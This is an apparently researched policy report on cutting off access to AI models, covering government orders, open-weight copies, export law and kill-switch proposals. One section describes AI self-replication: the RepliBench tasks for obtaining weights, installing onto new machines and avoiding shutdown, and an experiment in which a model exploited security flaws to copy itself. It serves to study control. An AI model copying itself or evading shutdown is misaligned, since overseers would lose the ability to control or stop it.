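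During AI outages, both kinds of bot kept trading within a few per cent of their normal rate, or faster. The comparison with nearby days rules out a fall of more than about a tenth for the first kind, and the limit for the second kind is even lower. The bots presumably ran on fixed code that did not call an AI model before each trade. Software that sends every decision to a model, such as the email program described earlier, would have stopped or needed a substitute.

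### The Pentagon's six months

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, decided to stop using Claude. The department had demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model, and Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

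That set a deadline of 2 September. The order also barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that Hegseth had cited an urgent national security interest that required immediate action. Even so, the order let the department keep using Claude for up to six months while it found replacements. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Replacing a model on those networks presumably takes more testing and approval than in an ordinary office.

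It is unclear whether the department met its deadline. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported in late September that a court ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. This suggests the work was unfinished more than three weeks after the deadline, but the article gives no figures on how much remained.

By then Anthropic had won one case and lost another. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation made under a different law, which requires an adversary to engage in sabotage or subversion. The judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as having "manipulated"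 the product under the law used for that exclusion, whatever Anthropic's motives. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including further review.

In this case the customer cut itself off while the supplier was still willing to serve it. The court accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. A customer that depends on someone else's model therefore has to worry about the supplier changing it as well as withdrawing it. The 180 days are only a rough guide to how long replacement takes, because they were a legal limit and some offices may have switched much sooner.

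### Piracy sites and attack services

No one has yet measured what happens when several AI suppliers disappear at once. But researchers have measured how users responded when courts and police shut down other online services, one at a time or in large groups.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, users moved to other piracy sites and VPN services, and their use of legal sites did not rise. When the providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, the researchers found that users pirated less and increased their use of legal subscription services by 7% to 12%. They attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site, which rises when many sites disappear together. They followed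 users for only three months after each round of blocking, so they could not tell how long the effects lasted (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2020).

Police have taken similar action against "booters", websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood a target with internet traffic until its connection or server fails. In December 2018, the FBI took down 15 of them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily, and that one booter soon resumed under a new web address.

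In December 2022 the police tried again on a larger scale, seizing the sites of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized 11 more sites, most of them belonging to booters that had come back after the first round. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the results using several independent sets of attack records.

| Action | Services removed | What followed |
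|---|---|---|
| Piracy block, 2012 | 1 dominant site | Users moved to other piracy sites and VPNs |
| Piracy block, 2014 | 53 sites | Less piracy, and 7–12% more use of legal subscription sites |
| Booter takedown, 2018 | 15 sites | A temporary fall in attack traffic |
| Booter takedown, December 2022 | 48 booters | 20–40% fewer attacks, for about six weeks at most |
| Booter takedown, May 2023 | 11 booters | All 11 returned, with no clear fall in attacks |

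Of the 48 booters taken down in the first round, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most of their customers did not follow them to their new addresses, which drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. But the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the demand, or that customers found other services or methods. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both rounds. The takedown may also have reduced attacks by less than the table indicates, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

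### What made the effects larger or longer

In the piracy cases, the most important factor was removing many substitutes at once. Users who lost one site knew where to find another, but many gave up when they lost dozens. Even removing half the market was not enough in the booter cases, because the remaining services and new entrants met demand within weeks.

Repeating the action had mixed effects. Police warnings, arrests and fake booter sites seem to have made users warier, and some operators quit. But the operators who remained recovered faster. Once it had registered a new address, a typical booter took eight hours to get a site running after the first seizures and two hours after the second.

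From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reduce demand for these attacks by spending a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning would-be customers that the attacks are illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

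The June 2026 withdrawal was most like the block on The Pirate Bay, because it removed one leading service and left several good substitutes. If every frontier developer withdrew its best model on the same day, users would have to switch to less capable older or open-weight models, and some would probably use AI less.

The comparison is less useful for predicting how long a cut-off would last. A booter's operator is already breaking the law and can copy the site to a new address within hours. Anthropic still had the weights of Fable 5 in June, but a company with offices, investors and contracts cannot defy its government by reopening under another name. New suppliers also take longer to appear, because a newcomer can set up a booter in days but cannot build a frontier model in six weeks. A closed model can therefore stay offline much longer than a booter if nobody outside the company has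 a copy.

The users also differ in what they can switch to. Someone who gives up piracy may have to start paying for films, and someone who wants to attack a website has no legal alternative. Most people who lose access to an AI model can legally switch to a comparable one the same day, often at a lower price. Evidence from booter and piracy-site shutdowns may therefore overstate how disruptive cutting off a single AI model would be.

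The film industry wanted pirates to switch to paid services, so it gained when they did. But someone who wants to slow frontier AI gains little when a customer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, because the money still goes to a frontier developer. A move to a cheaper open-weight model would take more money out of frontier development.

### The people who cannot switch quickly

A business that has built a model into its products has to do more than choose another supplier. Its engineers have to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, rerun their tests and find out where the new model makes different mistakes. Its lawyers may need to agree new terms for customers' data. A large company can prepare by keeping a second model tested and ready, but a small one may not be able to afford that.

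Employees also have fewer options than people working on their own. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their computers. This could help explain why, in their first study, only programmers who named an organisation published fewer releases. A national ban therefore tends to most affect people whose employers follow the rules, while someone determined to misuse a model can work from a private computer.

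The Pentagon's order put its contractors in a similar position. A contractor could keep using Claude for other customers, but had to keep it out of all work for the department. A large firm might give separate teams separate tools, but a small one that relied on Claude might find it easier to drop it altogether. The order would then also affect work it did not cover.

If Bonabi and colleagues are right that programmers took up fewer new languages during the Italian ban, some of the harm would have come later, when those programmers lacked a skill they would otherwise have learned.

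Averages can hide these people. If one user in 50 could do no work during a cut-off and everyone else worked as normal, average output would fall by only 2%. Kreitmeir and Raschky's larger study could not have distinguished a fall that small from no effect, even with 36,000 programmers.

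## Can a model be recalled once others hold a copy?

All the cut-offs described so far worked because users relied on someone else to run the model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 away from everyone in June 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 about six weeks later, and after that it could not withdraw the model, because people with their own copies no longer needed its permission to run it.

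The developer also can't repair the copies that others hold. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, ban users, improve safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. Anthropic could respond to the bypass in Fable 5 with a new classifier. If someone finds a similar problem in K3, Moonshot can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

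Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says basic techniques can cheaply remove this behaviour from an open-weight model. A more lasting defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns harmful skills. Early evidence suggests this can work, though it is unclear how precisely developers can target those skills without damaging useful ones.

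### Releases, leaks and theft

Most copies exist because a developer chose to publish the weights. The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA models. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a method of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. Within days, hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops. The smallest version had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which took up only about 3.5 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

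A thief would have to copy the weights out of the network of the developer or one of its hosts. The files for K3 total 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to send at a billion bits per second, or about two weeks at 10 million. Limiting how fast the servers can send data to the outside world therefore gives the defenders more time to notice the theft.

A state or a rival company would probably keep a stolen copy secret, so the developer might withdraw the model without knowing someone else was still running it. If the thief published the weights instead, reputable hosts would probably refuse to serve them, but anyone with enough hardware could still run the model.

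### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's model card says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a four-bit format, or about half a byte per parameter. A first estimate of its size is therefore

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could barely hold that much. But the actual files are larger, partly because the format also stores scaling factors shared by blocks of parameters. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide by a company that rents out chips, measured them at 1,561 gigabytes. The weights alone would need twelve H200s.

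Hyperstack's method splits every layer of the model evenly among the chips. The number of chips therefore has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads, the parallel units that relate pieces of text to each other, and the 7,168 numbers it uses to represent each piece. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 divide both, so twelve chips would not work. K3 needs 16 H200s, or 32 of the older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Only 104 billion parameters are active for any one piece of text, but the next piece may need different ones, so all the model's parameters have to stay in memory.

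Hyperstack tried this on 28 July, the day after the weights came out. It downloaded the files in about 32 minutes and had K3 answering requests on 32 H100s eleven minutes after starting the software. The chips cost $64 an hour, or about $1,540 a day and $560,000 a year, at a discounted rate for spare capacity that the vendor can take back at any time. Hyperstack's guide is also an advertisement, but it includes detailed logs of the run. According to the logs, the server had room for about 140,000 tokens of text in progress, shared among at most 49 requests. That might be enough for a small team but not for a busy public service.

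A public service would need more hardware. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and several machines for production traffic. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production but has not published a minimum.

Most users have no reason to rent a cluster. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, the $64 it costs to rent Hyperstack's cluster for an hour would buy about 4.3 million output tokens. Ignoring the cost of input, renting the cluster saves money only for someone who generates more than that every hour. Most people who use K3 therefore still depend on a company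 that can cut them off.

### Could a model copy itself?

An AI system might one day make copies of itself without anyone deciding that it should. It would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run them on, install itself there and avoid being shut down.

AISI uses a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to replicate itself. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

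RepliBench tests simplified versions of each task separately, often with simulated services. AISI says a model that cannot do all of them probably cannot copy itself, but success on every one would not prove that it can. To copy itself, a model would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of the four stages, it would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The real stages are harder than the tests, but a model could try more than once.

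Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that there was also "not yet evidence" that models try to copy themselves spontaneously. These findings predate the models of 2026, which are much better at hacking. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a model exploited security flaws to copy itself to another server. The researchers had deliberately made the systems vulnerable, and real networks often have stronger protection.

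Hardware is a further obstacle for a large model like K3. A copy that K3 made of itself would need as many chips as any other copy, and the chips' owner might notice the bill or the lost capacity. A small model would be easier to hide. The first stage would also be easy for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights.

### What K3 could do for an attacker

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so testers have to find any dangers beforehand. The UK and US governments jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights.

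CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. Each task gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets in building an attack. The 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the software that runs programs on web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on the target. K3 never achieved this, but the most capable closed models did on an average of 20 tasks.

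The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the end. The models also started with access to the network. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it that initial access. The ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and the agencies could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

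K3's disadvantage may be smaller for an ordinary attacker than these results suggest. The agencies switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

K3 may also become more useful to attackers as people build better tools around it. Without changing a leading model, AISI improved its instructions and tools and raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If someone finds a similar improvement for K3, everyone who holds the weights can use it.

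AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. AISI also found that open-weight models reach the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months, so withdrawing a dangerous closed model may give defenders only about that long to prepare.

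### What can still limit a released model

Governments and companies can still make an open-weight model harder to use. There are no good measurements of how much each method reduces use, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

| Method | Who can keep using the model | Likely reduction in use |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the weights from a download site | Anyone who has them or finds another source | Small once copies have spread |
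| Stop companies from hosting it | Customers of foreign hosts, and people with their own hardware | Large for a big model if most hosts comply |
| Restrict the supply of chips | Owners of existing chips, and users of small models | Gradual, and affects other models too |
| Ban its use | People who ignore the ban or live elsewhere | Large among law-abiding companies, small among criminals |

Removing K3 from Hugging Face, where Moonshot published the weights, would mostly inconvenience people who had not yet downloaded them. The vLLM guide also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site that hosts a version of K3 adapted for Huawei chips. K3's size makes it slower to share than LLaMA was, but an organisation that can afford the hardware to run it will not find the download difficult.

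Hosting companies are a better target because so few users can run K3 themselves, and K3's licence makes these companies easier to regulate. Graham and Xu explain in *Kimi's Tightrope* that a company selling access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million a year, as almost every cloud platform's does. They warn that this requirement creates a new risk for K3 while the US government is considering restrictions on Chinese models. If the government barred American companies from making such agreements, the main clouds could not legally offer K3. Companies that run the model only for their own purposes need no agreement.

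American officials have also considered less direct methods. The Week's *AI* reports that in 2025 officials discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Many hosts might have dropped the models rather than take that risk. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an Axios report that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to restrict such models.

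If 90% of American use of K3 went through hosts, every American host dropped it, and half of their customers moved to foreign hosts, American use would fall by 45%. These shares are invented, but they show why the effect of such a ban depends on how easily customers can switch to foreign hosts. The evidence from piracy sites suggests that removing many hosts together would work better than removing one.

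A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restrictions would weaken American startups without stopping the models from spreading. The companies have a commercial interest in cheap models, but they are right that a domestic ban would not affect copies in other countries. A ban could still greatly reduce use in the United States. That might be enough if officials were worried about American companies depending on Chinese technology, but a ban would do much less against foreign hackers.

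Limiting chip supply could restrict how many copies of a large model people can run, especially if governments could track the chips. But someone who already has 32 H100s can run K3 on them instead of another model. People can also distil a large model into a smaller one that needs less hardware, though the smaller model will usually be less capable.

### The case for a copy that nobody can take away

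The June withdrawal made the benefits of open weights easier to see. A company with its own copy of a model does not have to worry about the supplier changing it or withdrawing it at short notice. AISI adds that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Defenders can use open-weight models as well as attackers can. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). This shows that a defender found GLM-5.2 useful in responding to a real attack, though not that it was better than a closed model for the job.

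Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to countries without a frontier developer as one of several hedges against losing access to American models. They consider this hedge more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to politics. A government that relied on K3 through a commercial cloud could lose access if the host came under American pressure. To avoid that, it would need its own copy and enough chips to run it. A large country or company could afford Hyperstack's cluster at roughly half a million dollars a year, but a small hospital probably could not. It would have to use a smaller model or share the hardware.

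### What copies mean for slowing development

An open-weight model limits how much a developer loses when cut off from closed ones. The earlier formula for delay compares the lost model with the best one still available, and a developer with enough chips can always run K3. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, K3 scores 67.5 according to Moonshot's model card, compared with 70.0 for Fable 5 and 59.0 for Opus 4.8. If research speed rose in proportion to these scores, a developer that replaced Fable 5 with K3 would work at about 96% of its previous pace and lose about 13 days of progress in a year.

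The real loss could be larger or smaller. Test scores are a poor guide to output, as the pull-request study showed, and running K3 would take chips away from other research. K3 will also become a weaker substitute as closed models improve, until someone releases the weights of a better model.

Other developers can learn from K3 without running it. Moonshot has published details of its design, which the company estimates makes K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its previous generation. If the design works, rivals can use the same ideas in their next models, even after every copy of K3's weights is deleted.

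## How far does one government's order reach?

How much a government can stop depends on where the company, its staff, its weights and its data centres are. The United States could get Fable 5 withdrawn worldwide in June 2026 because Anthropic is an American company. The United States has no such power over Moonshot, and Britain has little power over either company.

Suppose a British hospital uses Claude on Amazon's servers in London. The American government can cut the hospital off by sending an order to Anthropic in San Francisco. If the British government shut the London data centre, the hospital would lose service only until Amazon sent the hospital's requests to servers in another country. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, written by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, similarly argues that European companies that move their AI work to Frankfurt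 may still use a model hosted elsewhere and rely on login and monitoring services in several countries.

| What a country has | What its government can stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The company's head office | The company's service and training anywhere, if the company obeys | Other companies' work, and copies that others hold |
| Some of the company's staff | The work those people do there | The work of colleagues abroad |
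| A data centre with the weights | Training and inference in that building | The same model in other buildings |
| Only customers | Legal sales and use in the country | Development, and use through foreign connections |

Few governments have much of the frontier AI industry within their borders besides its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries.

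### What American export law covers

The Commerce Department normally changes its export rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. An "is-informed" letter like Lutnick's skips that process and takes effect at once. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, it first enforced export controls on access to an AI model in June 2026. He distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and all access to it.

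The law is clearest about the weights, because they are the technology itself. A government that controls them can stop a developer from sending a copy to a data centre abroad. It can also restrict the developer's staff at home, because the "deemed-export" rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer without a green card opened the files in San Francisco, this would count as an export to India. But a control on weights does not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them.

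The United States briefly had a general rule on weights. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last days, in January 2025. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Doing that much computation in 100 days would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

The framework also divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and the rest faced a cap on the computing power they could import. Some allies subject to the cap objected. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The older laws behind it remained in force, so the Commerce Department could still act against Anthropic a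 year later. Unlike the framework, the letter of June 2026 came without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

A model's outputs may count as controlled technology too. The export regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which include software for conducting cyberattacks. If Claude explained to a foreign user how to build such software, its answer might be an export. Most of Claude's answers contain no such information, so this argument supports a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters cannot reliably block the dangerous ones. This is partly why Anthropic and the government argued so hard over how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

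Using a model remotely is much less clearly an export in itself. The United States has not traditionally applied export controls to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law was not enough. The bill was not yet law when he was writing in mid-June. A court might still have accepted the government's reading, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to clear up doubts about existing law. But Anthropic complied within hours, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later, so the episode did not settle the question.

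The uncertainty made little practical difference to customers. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, even though the licence requirement applied to Anthropic, not the platforms.

The government may not need such letters in future. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let it approve customers for their most advanced systems, and that an executive order in June set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Customers abroad may then never get a model in the first place. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic offered a later model, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted American organisations and withheld it from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had tested Mythos Preview only months earlier. It is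 unclear whether Anthropic decided this itself or the American government asked it to.

Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessments found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to provide that protection by setting standards and a defined process.

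### Britain's proposed kill switch

The British government has much less control over frontier AI development. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company. Britain could order the researchers in London to stop work, but Google could continue in California.

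Campaigners for a kill switch have concentrated on data centres. They tried to add one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The bill was introduced on 12 November 2025 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025).

In the spring of 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs from both main parties supported it, as did Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation.

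The amendment would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment in advance and hold regular exercises. The minister would have had to give the operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could have challenged the decision in the High Court. Before restarting after a shutdown, the data centre would have had to reduce the risk and set up monitoring.

The bill passed the Commons on 16 June without such a power. In the House of Lords in early September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a power to order emergency shutdowns, arguing that the government had no clear legal authority to do so. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Officials added that they were considering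 more targeted measures.

A British block would leave foreign developers free to carry on, as the government said. But Sobel's amendment was mainly about computers in Britain, and an order to a British data centre stops what runs there. Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that the country is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot switch off a threat within its borders. His examples were someone using British data centres to launch cyberattacks and a company secretly developing a dangerously capable system in Britain.

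A shutdown power would help in both cases, provided the operator or the government could identify the right machines. It would not stop an attack on a British hospital from servers in Virginia. The spokesperson's argument is therefore a poor reason to reject a British kill switch, though it does show that the protection would be limited.

Only the second of Miotti's examples bears on slowing development. A British order could halt a training run in Britain, but most frontier developers train their models abroad, and a company that feared such an order could build its next data centre in another country. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests that Britain could gain influence by massively expanding its data-centre capacity and building on open-weight models. More data centres would also bring more computing within reach of a British shutdown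 power, but the government would have to persuade companies to build them despite that new power.

Small installations could escape the power if it applied only to the data centres that the bill regulates. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the owner uses the centre only for its own needs. The bill also covers foreign operators that provide the service in the UK. An H100 and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, so the 32 chips that can run Kimi K3 need about 40 kilowatts. A company with those chips in its own building would be far below the threshold.

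Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a different objection, that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. A British kill switch does not help a company that loses its model because of an American order. On 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, MPs voted 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy for reducing such risks (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

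### What Britain did instead

It was unclear whether the bill covered AI models. A UK Parliament amendment paper shows that Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions to find out whether the government thought the existing wording included AI agents and large language models.

The government then proposed its own clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October and says it is meant to help explain how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith thinks it goes much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and sanction those that refused. If a British energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier.

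The House of Lords added a clause on AI agents to the bill, which MPs have since debated again. Neither Smith nor Miller describes a power to switch a model off. Miller, in *Cyber security*, presents the clause as more limited than Smith does. He says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would report near misses only voluntarily. Miller, who works for HelmGuard, a company that monitors AI agents, wants tougher rules, while Smith worries about excessive ones.

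Smith's clause could still give Britain some influence over foreign developers, because a company that wants British customers has a reason to cooperate. But a developer could also decide that a small market is not worth the trouble. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. She blames regulation, but companies may also launch later for commercial reasons.

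Other government amendments would set up a regime for high-risk vendors and let ministers require companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing, according to Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Such powers would let the government keep a supplier it distrusted out of important British systems, but would not let it force a foreign supplier to keep serving them.

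The bill was still not law on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better models without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He said the AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

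Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the technology should stay out of the hands of bad actors and benefit the public. Burnham also said the government would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the announcement did not mention a power to shut down AI systems.

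Burnham's first aim resembles what supporters of a kill switch want, but he is seeking it through international agreement. That makes sense for a country with few frontier developers, since only the countries that have them can order them to stop. It also makes his plan depend on the United States, where President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Europe's power over its market

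The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that Britain lacks. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. TechRadar's article correctly notes that there is no red button in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks, protect their systems and report serious incidents.

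The Commission would usually start by asking for documents, and can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough. It may then hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and leave the model on sale. A developer that ignores a request to withdraw a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

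The Commission does not appear to have used this power. It could not have done so during the June withdrawal, because under the Act as originally adopted its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

A European withdrawal would probably not spread to the rest of the world as the American one did. AI vendors can limit use by region more easily than by nationality, so a developer could block Europe and keep serving everyone else. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept it available in neighbouring countries.

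If a European order forced a developer to withdraw a model, the lost sales would hurt, especially if the withdrawal lasted, but the developer could still train the model's successor in the United States. The order also could not retrieve copies of weights that the developer had already published. The threat of withdrawal may matter more than the withdrawal itself, because a company that wants to keep its European customers might accept safety conditions and then find it easiest to apply them everywhere.

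### How an order can weaken the next one

An order that works today may give customers a reason to find alternatives that the next one can't reach. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country that depends on another for an important technology will look for an alternative once it sees that the supplier's government can cut off access. They build on the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how states at the centre of financial and internet networks can use that position to cut others off. Cutting countries off encourages them to leave the network, and doing it repeatedly makes them leave faster.

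Their first precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the software, and American companies lobbied against the rules, which the government had largely dismantled by 2000. The precedent applies well to open-weight models, which people can also copy for almost nothing. It applies less well to Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can copy the weights, and a published method for training a frontier model is of little use without the chips.

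Satellite navigation is a better comparison for closed models. The United States ran GPS, made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia restored its GLONASS system, Europe built Galileo, and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. European countries paid for their own system even though they were American allies and had every reason to expect GPS to keep working. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of continued access to AI are even less credible, because the models belong to private companies with obligations to their shareholders as well as to their government.

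But Galileo was aiming for a standard that hardly changed. A satellite system that can locate a ship to within a few metres remains useful for decades, whereas a frontier model soon falls behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and by 3.5 a year since 2020. At those rates, the cost would rise between 14-fold and 43-fold while a country spent three years trying to reach the frontier.

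Matching the model that was best when the project began would be much easier. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after three years the country would need about a twenty-third as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. They recommend cheaper ways to reduce the risk of a cut-off, and the table shows their cost estimates and the dependence that would remain.

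| Option | Rough cost | What the country would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight or licensed models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips and someone else's model |
| Adapt an open-weight model to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | A good open-weight model to start from |
| Train people to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Developers' willingness to provide models for testing |
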